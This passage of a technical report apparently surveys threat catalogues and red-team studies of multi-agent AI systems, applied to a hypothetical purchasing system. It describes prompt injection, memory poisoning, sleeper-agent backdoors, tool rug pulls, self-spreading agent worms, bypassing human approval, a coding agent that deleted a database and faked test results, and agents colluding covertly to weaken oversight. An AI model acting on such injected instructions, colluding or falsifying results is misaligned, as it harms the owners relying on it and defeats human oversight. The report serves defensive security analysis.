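Chu did all the coding alone, so there is no evidence yet that two analysts would fill in the grid the same way. Chu tried other codings for the eight most doubtful papers, which changed the count in the nearly empty zone by at most two. The zone's share stayed below 9 per cent under random changes to the data. As Chu acknowledges, these checks cannot detect a consistent bias, and one of the coding rules could introduce one. Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster class, which moves papers out of that zone.

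Chu also departs from the survey's own rules in a worked example, which classifies a study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Chu places the study in both the cross-session and open-ended classes, although the rules reserve the cross-session class for attacks that write to memory, which this attack does not do. Chu also counts the study under governance, despite describing its relevance to governance as discussion rather than contribution. If the person who devised these rules finds them hard to apply, other analysts probably will too.

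Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven cells that have no published defence, but the true number is at least four. Six of the seven contain papers, and although not every paper describes an attack, the sleeper-agent study does. It sits in the foundation layer's open-ended cell, which is not among Chu's three. Companies may use unpublished defences in these seven cells, which Chu did not count. A cell without a dagger does not necessarily have a defence that works. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests a cross-session or open-ended attack, so nobody can use them to compare defences against these attacks.

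#### The theorem

Chu also offers a theorem: a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another. It depends on three assumptions. The layers must work on separate kinds of data, such as model weights at layer 1 and stored memories at layer 3. The control must read only its own layer's data. And the attack must stay in its own layer, leaving the data in all the others statistically unchanged. It follows that

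Pr(alert | attack) = Pr(alert | no attack)

because the control receives the same input either way. The proof is sound but the result is close to a restatement of the assumptions: a check that sees no trace of an attack cannot notice it.

The theorem's usefulness depends on how often real attacks meet these conditions, and Chu's own examples mostly don't. The help-desk text enters in a document, moves into memory and ends in a call to the refund tool, so a filter that reads incoming documents might catch it before it reaches memory. Chu's three typical attack chains also cross layers, and Chu notes in an appendix that the theorem does not cover such attacks. The assumption about controls is also doubtful. Chu considers it realistic because most defences read one kind of data, but 5 of the 15 types of defence in the survey protect two layers.

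In the purchasing system, the false account number passes through the mailbox, R, M and B. A filter on the mailbox will read it but may let it through, since a supplier's new bank details look like ordinary business mail. The filter would then have failed because the lie is plausible, which has nothing to do with layers, so the theorem gives the company no reason to dismiss the filter. The theorem supports a more modest rule, which is to check whether any control reads the data at each place an attack passes through.

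### OWASP's two lists

OWASP sorts by attack instead. Version 1.1 of its guide, from December 2025, lists 17 threats and groups them under six questions about the system.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Goal manipulation; misaligned and deceptive behaviour; untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucination |
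| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply-chain compromise |
| Does the system rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to work well? | Overwhelming the human reviewer; manipulating the user |
| Do several agents interact? | Poisoned communication; human attacks on the group; rogue agents |

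The questions save time on a simple system, because a "no" removes a whole row. The purchasing company answers yes to all six, so it must consider all 17 threats. The list's main strength for a company like this is its scenarios, which are concrete enough to compare with a real design. In one, hidden instructions lead a business assistant to replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user pays. In another, an attacker corrupts the refund policy in a memory that several customer-service agents share.

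That second scenario is close to the false bank account, and OWASP files it under memory poisoning. But the tool misuse category also has a scenario about poisoned memory, and the poisoned communication category includes corrupting the agents' shared knowledge. For memory poisoning, OWASP advises validating what goes into memory, isolating sessions and keeping snapshots so that the owner can restore an earlier state. For poisoned communication, it advises authenticating messages and seeking agreement among several agents before critical decisions. Authentication would not help here, because R really did write the note.

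OWASP did not intend the list to be complete. It refers readers to other publications for general threats to software, programming interfaces and AI models, so a team that uses only this guide will miss those threats.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present a shorter list for the same organisation:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
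4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Ten headings are few enough to discuss in one meeting, and most have a real incident as an example. The false bank account goes under the sixth. But the headings mix causes with effects. Poisoned memory is a cause of harm and a cascading failure is a possible effect, so one attack can fall under both headings. No heading covers resource overload, so the supplier's agent that keeps B haggling all night has no obvious place.

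Analysts classified two of the same incidents differently in the two OWASP lists. In one incident, an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. In the other, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide it. The longer guide files both under supply-chain compromise. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as their example of tool misuse and Replit as their example of a rogue agent. Each choice is defensible, but a company that counted its incidents by OWASP heading would get different totals depending on which list it used.

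### MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2

MITRE ATLAS is one of two older reference works on attacks against AI in general. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes it as a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against systems with AI in them. A tactic is what the attacker wants at some stage, such as a lasting foothold, and a technique is a way to get it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so security staff who already sort incidents by ATT&CK can add AI incidents without learning a new scheme. Chu objects that such a catalogue describes what the attacker is doing but not where the defender can intervene.

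NIST AI 100-2 is the US standards institute's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on models that learn from data. Its agreed terms for attacks such as data poisoning are useful when a threat involves the model itself. For the purchasing company, they would apply more often to attacks on the model behind R or B than to attacks on the messages between them.

NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS both change over time, and people cite old editions. Nguyen and colleagues use the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, while OWASP's December 2025 guide still refers readers to the 2023 edition. Chu compared the Layered Attack Surface Model with ATLAS version 4.5, from 2024. Coverage of agents is a recent concern, so an analyst should check the current edition before concluding that either work omits a threat.

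### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It was mostly a forecast based on interviews and threat modelling. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, revises it after a year of attacks on deployed systems and adds seven failure modes. The examples in the right-hand column apply these seven to the purchasing system.

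| New failure mode | What happens | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | An outside component contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour | A new tool's description steers B towards one supplier |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task change its final goal | A product page leads B to buy the dearest model as "best value" |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims an identity or permission it lacks, and the orchestrator does not check | R reports to O that H has approved a purchase |
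| Visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent | B reads tiny text in a product photo |
| Session contamination | Early information biases later steps without triggering a control | S opens a negotiation with a false market price |
| Protocol and plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into MCP or a similar protocol | One tool server overrides another |
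| Capability disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | B tells S above what price H must approve |

Microsoft's best argument for its list is that testers made real systems fail. They most consistently did this by bypassing human approval. Sometimes they sent so many requests that people stopped reading them. Sometimes they manipulated systems that did not ask for approval every time, or split a harmful action into steps too small to need review. In several tests, an attack that began with outside content did serious damage, such as stealing data, although no human did anything after starting the agent. H-O and O-H are therefore surfaces too, and the company should not treat H's approval as a final safeguard.

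Indirect prompt injection was the testers' most reliable way into the system, and they often combined it with memory poisoning, which took only one successful injection. Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on learning how the system worked, which the testers could often do just by asking it. A supplier could learn from the purchasing system's leaked prompt exactly how to stay below the approval limit, whereas a web shop's developers might see a leaked prompt as only an embarrassment.

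Microsoft's announcement describes these results as "high frequency" or "very high frequency" without giving counts. Red teams also choose what to try, so the results show which attacks work on the tested systems, but not how often criminals use them. Even so, the results are better evidence than a forecast and should influence which threats a team examines first.

The classes overlap at least as much as OWASP's. A tool description with hidden instructions could count as supply-chain compromise or protocol abuse, and also as goal hijacking if it changes the agent's aim. Microsoft recommends asking of each failure mode whether it can occur, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Overlap does little harm in this process, because it only means that the team spends time considering some attacks twice.

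### What "65.3 per cent coverage" means

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure which catalogue covers the most threats. They compiled thousands of pages of technical description of agent systems and used a generative AI model to identify about 1,700 candidate threats in it. One professional with a certificate in agentic AI reviewed the candidates for accuracy and relevance, and revised or removed the poor ones. The resulting taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories. The researchers then scored 16 security frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale.

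OWASP's work on agents scored highest overall, at 65.3 per cent. It also scored highest for the design phase of a project, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led for development and operation. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, the risk from an agent behaving differently each time, with an average mark of 1.231. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

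OWASP's 65.3 per cent cannot be the share of all threats that it covers. An overall share is an average of the shares in each category, so OWASP would have to cover most of the threats in at least one category to reach that figure, and the study reports that no framework does.

The figures fit together if the marks run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the points earned out of the maximum. The study sets an average of 2 as the minimum it expects, which would suit such a scale. On this reading, a framework that ignored all 193 threats would still score 33.3 per cent. OWASP's average mark would be 0.653 × 3 = 1.96, just short of the expected minimum. Measured from the lowest possible mark to the highest, OWASP would be

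(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 48 per cent

of the way up.

The ranking also depends on the reference list. The researchers instructed the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single, stateless models, so the list favours frameworks about agents over broader ones such as NIST's. Some entries also overlap. One covers tools that run unseen behind several kinds of interface, including inline suggestions, and another covers inline suggestions alone. OWASP's first place is a fair reason to start with its guide, but not to use it alone.

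### One threat in every catalogue

The table shows where the false bank account would go in each scheme. For ATLAS and NIST, it gives the nearest fit to how each one divides attacks, not the title of an entry. The table leaves out the draft second version of MAESTRO.

| Catalogue | Main place | Other places with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, first version | Data operations | Agent ecosystem, as tool misuse |
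| Layered Attack Surface Model | Memory, cross-session | Tool execution, where the e-mail arrives |
| OWASP, 17 threats | Memory poisoning | Tool misuse; poisoned communication |
| OWASP, top ten | Memory and context poisoning | Cascading failures |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for keeping a foothold | A technique for getting in |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
| Microsoft | Memory poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
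| Nguyen and colleagues | Memory poisoning | Injection; trust exploitation |

Most of the newer catalogues have a class for poisoned memory, but they differ mainly in what a team can learn from it. "Data operations" indicates where the problem occurred but not what went wrong. "Memory poisoning" identifies the attack, and "cross-session" adds when to expect the harm. NIST's nearest term, data poisoning, could mislead because it usually refers to training data, and this attack involves no retraining. None of the labels covers the payment, the step at which the company loses money.

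### A usable combination

A team can combine the useful parts of several catalogues by labelling each threat with its component, property and persistence. The component is the element of the diagram where something goes wrong. The property is the one that fails there, out of the six security properties behind STRIDE, such as integrity or authorisation. The persistence is one of Chu's four time classes.

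An attack that passes through several components gets a row for each, so nobody has to decide which one it "really" belongs to. The false bank account needs three:

| Component | Property violated | Persistence | What goes wrong | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Authentication | Instant | R accepts a stranger's e-mail as the supplier's | Confirm the change through a known contact |
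| M | Integrity | Cross-session | M keeps the false number for later use | Record the source of every entry and hold new bank details for review |
| B-P | Authorisation | Instant | B pays an account that no human has confirmed | Block payments to unconfirmed accounts |

The components come from the diagram, so they don't overlap, and each one suggests where a defence could go. The properties are less clear-cut. Suppose a supplier's agent talks B into paying too much. B had permission to buy and nobody altered any data, so an analyst might decide that no property failed. The company should agree in advance to treat this as a loss of integrity in B's decisions, and the team should write down its ruling on each similar case that comes up. Nobody has tested whether analysts using these labels agree, but a team can easily check by having two people label the same twenty threats separately.

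The scheme is complete only if the diagram is, and the catalogues are most useful for checking the diagram. After labelling its own threats, the team can go through OWASP's 17 threats and Microsoft's seven additions and ask whether each could happen in its system. If a threat could happen but fits no component, the diagram is missing one.

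## Surfaces at the agents, their tools and the links between them

Some of the purchasing system's surfaces belong to a single agent, such as its inbox, tools and credentials. Others, such as the messages between agents, exist only because several agents work together. An analyst used to single agents may overlook these, and researchers have tested them less. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code, data or other test material. They found that most of the attacks in those 22 targeted single agents, but did not claim that this holds for all research.

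### What each agent exposes

The analyst can go through this list once for every agent.

| Surface | What enters | Who can write to it | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Requests and approvals | The user, or anyone with the user's account | What can a request make the agent do without a further check? |
| Retrieved content | E-mails, web pages, documents, images | Anyone who can get text in front of the agent | What can the agent still do after reading a stranger's text? |
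| Tool descriptions | Names, instructions and parameters | Whoever maintains the tool or its server | Who would notice if a description changed after approval? |
| Tool results | Data, error messages, confirmations | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data it returns | Does free text in the result reach the model? |
| Generated code | Programs that the agent writes and runs | The model, under the influence of whatever it has read | What can the code reach while it runs? |
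| Credentials | Requests to use a key or password | Any agent or program that can reach the key | What is the worst action this key permits? |
| Runtime software | All of the above, as raw data | Its developers, and anyone who sends it input | Which check comes between the input and the action? |
| Human approval | A request for a decision | Usually the agent that wants the approval | Does the person see the action itself or an agent's description of it? |

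#### User input and retrieved content

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attacks through these two surfaces in a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. They tried 14 kinds of injection, with 50 prepared texts for each, on three models from 2024. An attempt counted as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. Instructions in the user's own input worked in 16 to 22 per cent of attempts, depending on the kind of injection. Instructions in documents, tool results and tool descriptions worked in 38 to 48 per cent. Each figure is for the most vulnerable of the three models rather than an average across them.

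Paul and Nandy think retrieved content is more dangerous than user input because hidden instructions blend into long, varied text. In the purchasing system, the mail reader R and the buyer B read such text all day. The human approver H writes much less, so an attack through user input would most likely start with someone stealing H's account.

#### Tools, and the four surfaces of MCP

An agent that uses tools through MCP also depends on the connection to each tool and on the server that provides it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) sorts 23 attack vectors by four surfaces.

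| MCP surface | What it covers | Vectors | Example in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Descriptions, parameters and returned values | 7 | A delivery tracker has an extra parameter, which B fills with negotiated prices |
| Transport | Messages and sessions between agent and server | 4 | An attacker resends an old request, and the tool places the order again |
| Server | The server's code, updates and suppliers | 6 | A currency converter starts copying data a month after the company approved it |
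| Composition | Combinations of tools, servers and agents | 6 | B reads a price list with one tool and sends it out with another |

The currency converter is an example of a "rug pull", in which a tool changes after someone has approved it. A company can guard against this by approving one version of a tool, recording its content hash and requiring new approval if the hash changes. That works only for code and descriptions the company can see. If the tool runs on someone else's server, its behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

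Composition takes the most work to check because each tool may pass review on its own, and ten tools make 90 ordered pairs. The analyst can shorten this by listing the tools that read sensitive data and those that send data out. With three of the first and two of the second, only six pairs need a close look. Such pairs are probably becoming more common. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of about 177,000 MCP tools in which the share that change something, rather than only read or compute, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

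#### Generated code and credentials

B writes its purchasing skills as code. A list of permitted tools does not limit this code, because a program can open any file or network connection that its host computer allows. Someone who influences the web page B is reading may therefore influence a program with much wider access than B's tools have. The analyst should check the machine's permissions as well as the agent's.

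Credentials need a similar check, because a key's purpose and its permissions often differ. The company gave B a payment key to pay approved suppliers, but unless the payment service P enforces a list of accounts, the key allows payments to anyone.

#### The runtime software

The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its prompts, interprets its replies, loads skills and checks permissions. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of one such runtime, OpenClaw. People run this open-source agent on their own computers, with access to their files, command line and messaging apps.

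They drew its data-flow diagram and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts the network. At each boundary, they asked what data an attacker controls, what privileged action can follow, and which code handles the step between. They then applied STRIDE, leaving out repudiation and most denial of service, and identified five classes of weakness. Each class has a yes-or-no question that another team can reuse.

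| Weakness | Question | A "no" in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | May this text sit among the model's trusted instructions? | An e-mail's subject line goes straight into R's standing prompt |
| Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe for the program that will execute it? | The name of an attachment becomes part of a command |
| Permission and isolation | Does this action stay within its permitted area and size? | A skill can open the folder that holds the payment key |
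| Network and communication | Can this request, log entry or error message safely go out? | A failed login writes B's password to a log |
| Authentication and authorisation | May this caller use this function? | Any program on the network can install a skill |

These weaknesses matter even if the model behaves perfectly. For example, if the runtime executes a new skill's set-up code before checking the skill's permissions, the model can't stop that code from running.

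The audit used 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote search rules from the 229 older advisories and tested them on the 217 newer ones. Semgrep, an established code scanner, found 22 per cent of the newer flaws with its standard rules and 67 per cent with the new ones. CodeQL, another established scanner, went from 14 to 75 per cent. A company that already scans its agents' code may therefore be missing most flaws of this type. The new rules also flag a lot of harmless code, so somebody has to sort the results by hand. Runtimes other than OpenClaw may have a different mix of flaws.

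#### Human approval

Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. One reason to expect the same weakness in the purchasing system is that H relies on a summary that the orchestrator O writes. If a hostile e-mail has influenced O, O's summary may make a fraudulent payment look legitimate. The company can reduce this risk by showing H the payee, account number and amount directly from the payment order, alongside O's explanation.

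### One agent compared with several

Most experiments cannot show whether dividing work among agents makes a system easier to attack, because they test only one arrangement. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) introduces WebMASLab, a test environment that keeps the task, model, tools and browser the same and changes only the number of agents. It compares a single agent that has every tool with a team made up of a dispatcher, a credential manager that alone can read stored passwords, and five specialists that can delegate to one another. The attacker controls only web content.

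They tested four models under three conditions: ordinary prompts, prompts with added security warnings, and a setting that makes agents plan before acting. Each combination had 12 runs. In the phishing attack, an e-mail links to a page that looks like Amazon's login but has a different address. In the "false fix" attack, a shop's checkout fails, and a forum post recommends fixing it by uploading the user's session data, which would let the attacker act as the logged-in user. The table shows how often each attack fully succeeded across the three conditions.

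| Model | Phishing, one agent | Phishing, team | False fix, one agent | False fix, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

The team did worse in five of the eight comparisons, though one of those differences was a single run. It did better in two, both with GPT-5.2. The large differences are more informative. GPT-5.4 working alone usually refused to enter an Amazon password at an address that wasn't Amazon's. In the team, the shopping specialist asked the credential manager for the password, and the credential manager supplied it without checking where it would go. Keeping passwords with one agent is normally good practice, but here that agent trusted the shopping specialist's request.

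GPT-5.2's better result against the false fix came mostly from a mistake that would also have stopped legitimate work. Malla and Siby read the GPT teams' logs and found that 22 of 26 failed attacks were stopped because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool.

#### The delegation loop

Their third attack works only on teams of agents. One website asks the visiting agent for its role and requires a second agent to confirm the visit on another site. That site names the first agent and asks the second agent to send a task back to it. The first agent is still waiting for an answer, and when it delegates again, it crashes CrewAI, the software that runs the team.

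With ordinary prompts, the attack worked in 100 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 58 per cent with GPT-5.4, but never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding security warnings to the prompts cut the rate to 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, but only to 67 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 42 per cent for GPT-5.4. Planning before acting did not reliably help. Without the warnings, even Sonnet 4.6 told the first website its role in every run, which the attacker could use in a different attack.

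The crash depends on how CrewAI handles unanswered requests. Other software might refuse the second delegation or let the agents continue until they had used up their budget. In the purchasing system, a supplier's agent could create a similar loop by sending B to O for a confirmation that O can get only from B. The analyst should ask what stops a task that keeps returning to the same agent. A counter in ordinary software is enough to stop the loop, even if the models don't detect it.

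### What exists only between agents

| Surface | What enters | Who can write to it | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Results, summaries, requests | The sender, and whoever wrote the text it read | Would the receiver act on this if it came from a stranger? |
| Shared context | Message history and common notes | Every agent with access | Which agents read this without needing it? |
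| Delegated permissions | Tasks with limits and approvals | The delegating agent | Can the receiver check who approved the task, and for what? |
| Orchestrator control | Progress reports, errors, plans | Every agent that reports to the orchestrator | Can a report change which agent acts next? |
| Discovery and registries | Descriptions of available agents | Anyone who can publish or edit one | What shows that the description is true? |
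| Agent identity | Names, keys, new members | Whoever can start an agent or copy its key | What could a second copy of this agent do? |
| Voting and merging | Answers and grades | Every agent with a vote | How many agents must an attacker influence? |

#### Messages and shared context

In Paul and Nandy's system, instructions inside one agent's reply led the next agent to overstep its role in 36 per cent of attempts. Imitating the format of a system message worked in 34 per cent, and a reply long enough to push the receiver's own instructions out of view worked in 28 per cent. A filter on incoming mail would miss these messages because they start inside the system. In the purchasing system, the R-O link deserves the closest scrutiny because R's summaries can pass on an outsider's instructions as if they were R's own.

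Sharing less text between agents slows the spread of malicious instructions. In an early experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, planted instructions that told each agent to copy them to the next. When agents saw only part of the message history, the attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often, because one agent that failed to copy the instructions broke the chain.

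But agents that see too little also miss warning signs. In WebMASLab's false-fix attack, the file specialist didn't know the file was sensitive when it uploaded the session data. The purchasing company should therefore choose what to share instead of just sharing less. R could send O the sender's address and the source of any account number as separate fields, and leave out the rest of the e-mail.

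#### Delegated permissions and the orchestrator

When O gives B a task with a spending limit, the limit is only text unless P enforces it. H's approval is also only text unless P enforces it, and P can check the approval only if it gets a record from H that B cannot write.

An orchestrator also depends on its agents' reports to decide what to do next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this. A web page or file contains a false error message suggesting that the content will open only if someone runs an attached program. The agent that reads it reports the error accurately, and the orchestrator, trying to complete the task, asks another agent to run the program. This is another example of the confused deputy, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a report from one of its own agents.

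The researchers tested five set-ups built with three frameworks, using four models from 2024. A malicious web page got the system to run harmful code 45 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up, while established injection texts succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs. The true averages may be higher, since the paper's results for individual models average roughly 49 to 77 per cent. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote it and a third agent ran it, a failure that testing each agent separately would not have exposed.

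Triedman and colleagues counted only the execution of malicious code, so their near-zero rate for ordinary injection does not mean that these systems resist it. Paul and Nandy counted any action outside an agent's role and found much higher rates.

Paul and Nandy list the orchestrator as a target for 9 of the 14 kinds of injection (their text counts 8). Injected instructions to send work to the wrong agent succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts, and instructions not to end a compromised task succeeded in 24 per cent. In the purchasing system, a supplier's website could report that card payment has failed and that the order needs a bank transfer. If O responds by giving B a new task with a new account number, O has authorised a payment because of an error message.

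#### Discovery and identity

So far B has dealt with a supplier's agent that the company already knows. If B looks for new suppliers through A2A, it will read their Agent Cards. An Agent Card is a file published at a standard web address that describes an agent's skills in ordinary language and gives its connection details. B's model reads this text before anyone has checked the agent behind it.

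Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Public discovery is still rare, though the count would not include companies' private registries. The paper describes ten ways to manipulate a card. Some influence the choice of agent, for instance through hidden instructions or invented accuracy figures. Others misstate what the agent does, for instance by listing cryptocurrency payments on a weather service's card. The rest hide the manipulation from automatic checks.

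A digital signature on the card does not solve this, because it proves who published the text but not that the text is true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also used language models to check cards. The best model caught 97.0 per cent of the attacks they had planted in real cards and flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless ones. On a second set of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent, so a company should test the model it plans to use. The checking model is also an attack surface, since a card can include text meant to influence it.

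An attacker can also pretend to be an agent that B already trusts. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, list false cards, stolen credentials, servers posing as those of a well-known company, and attacks that force two agents onto an older, weaker version of the protocol. They recommend a trusted registry of agents, among other measures. This helps, but anyone who can edit the registry can control which agents B finds there.

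Duplicates are easier to overlook than impostors. If someone copies B's key and starts a second B, P cannot tell the two apart. If the company limits spending per agent instead of per key or per account, each new copy also gets its own budget.

#### Voting and merging answers

Suppose the company replaces its auditor A with three auditors and accepts the majority's decision. If each one misses a bad purchase 10 per cent of the time, and they make mistakes independently, the majority misses it with probability

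3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. But if all three use the same model and read the same report from O, a report that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and the rate will stay near 10 per cent. An attacker needs to influence only the report. Using different models helps, and letting the auditors read P's payment records themselves helps more.

Letting agents discuss before they vote adds another attack surface. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes an attack in which a few hostile agents keep pressing one opinion until the others move towards it. The hostile agents need no hidden instructions or knowledge of the network. According to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), debate among agents does not consistently produce better answers than voting, so separate votes are the safer default for a check like A's.

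### How far an attack spreads

A cascade is an attack or error that passes from agent to agent. Lee and Tiwari simulated one in 2024, in which hostile instructions spread among groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. All 10 agents in the smallest group had copied the instructions after an average of 4.7 rounds. The group of 50 needed about 10.7 rounds, little more than twice as long for five times as many agents. At first the number of infected agents can double every round, and the spread slows only when most conversations involve agents that already have the instructions. But the attack soon died out unless it made agents rank the hostile text as an important memory.

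*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. A message led an agent to save hostile instructions among its own start-up instructions and pass them to other agents. Over 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when it spread through a malicious skill that agents recommended to one another. It travelled up to five steps. Plain-text copies became less accurate at each step because the models reworded them. Using a fixed web address or a skill package avoids this problem. OpenClaw's own isolation setting stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations examined in the study had it switched on.

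#### The shape of the network

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) names network structure, routing rules and shared memory as the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads. A common measure of spread is the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each affected agent passes a problem to. The problem grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), changing the links between agents from a ring to a "scale-free" network, where a few agents have most of the links, raised the reproduction number for false claims from 0.86 to 1.21.

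*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested three arrangements of agents against six kinds of attack. The benchmark has 300 attack cases across five fields, including finance and healthcare, and each field has a team of four agents. The table shows average results for ten models, all using the AutoGen framework.

| Attack | Central orchestrator | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who is next |
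|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Instructions in outside content | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradict the others | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

An orchestrator roughly halved the success rate of malicious instructions in outside content but did not protect against a hostile request, which reaches the orchestrator first. An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), also found that a hierarchy limits damage from agents lower in it. Faulty agents reduced a hierarchical team's performance by 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for two other structures. A central orchestrator therefore suits a system where the main danger is outside content,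 provided that the company protects the orchestrator better than the other agents.

In the purchasing system, R can bypass the orchestrator, O, by leaving a note in the shared memory, M. Suppose each step of an attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. R can reach B in two steps through either O or M, so each route succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and at least one succeeds 17 per cent of the time. If R could also write to B directly, at least one route would succeed 42 per cent of the time. The 30 per cent is invented, but the comparison shows why an unused direct link is worth blocking even when longer routes remain.

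The company should not count on keeping the layout of its agent network secret. *WebWeaver* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls a single agent can use the context that agent sees to work out which agents talk to each other. *Illusion* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise the layout, warns that a leaked layout helps attackers target the most critical agents.

### Collusion

Agents collude when they cooperate against their owner's interest. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) examines secret collusion, in which agents covertly steer outcomes, withhold information or weaken oversight. They might hide signals in ordinary messages, so a normal-looking transcript does not rule out collusion. The paper proposes examining the models' internal activity as well as their messages. Agents might also collude without an attacker. *Colosseum* (2026)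 looks for this by giving agents a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and comparing their behaviour with and without the channel.

Collusion had the lowest success rates in Kavathekar and colleagues' tests, but those rates probably understate the danger. In several cases, one colluding agent carried out the malicious task and the other did not, which lowered the score even though harm had occurred.

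The analyst can look for collusion without deciding how likely it is. Four agents make six pairs, and for each pair the analyst asks what harm the two could do together that neither could do alone. B and O are the most worrying pair, because B can make a bad payment and O can leave it out of its report to A. The company can prevent this by having P send payment records straight to A.

### When dividing the work helps

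Splitting a system into agents can also make it safer. If one agent did all the purchasing company's work, it would both read strangers' e-mails and hold the payment key. With R and B separate, an attacker who tricks R still has to get B to pay.

A second agent can also catch mistakes. In the 2024 study of faulty agents, letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that separate guard agents reduced the success rate of injections from 20–30 per cent to zero in 400 evaluations. The evaluations covered 55 types of attack, and an attacker who knew about the guards could write new ones.

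Paul and Nandy compared four defences, alone and together, in their six-agent system. The table shows the average success rate of each group of attacks.

| Defence | User input | Content from tools | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
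| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall drop from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. The bottom row, weighted by the number of attacks in each group, averages 3.2 per cent, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. The reduction is large either way, and the defences added only about 5 per cent to the running time. But the tests used a fixed set of attack texts, which had been refined to get past the prompts and not the new defences. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85 per cent of the time.

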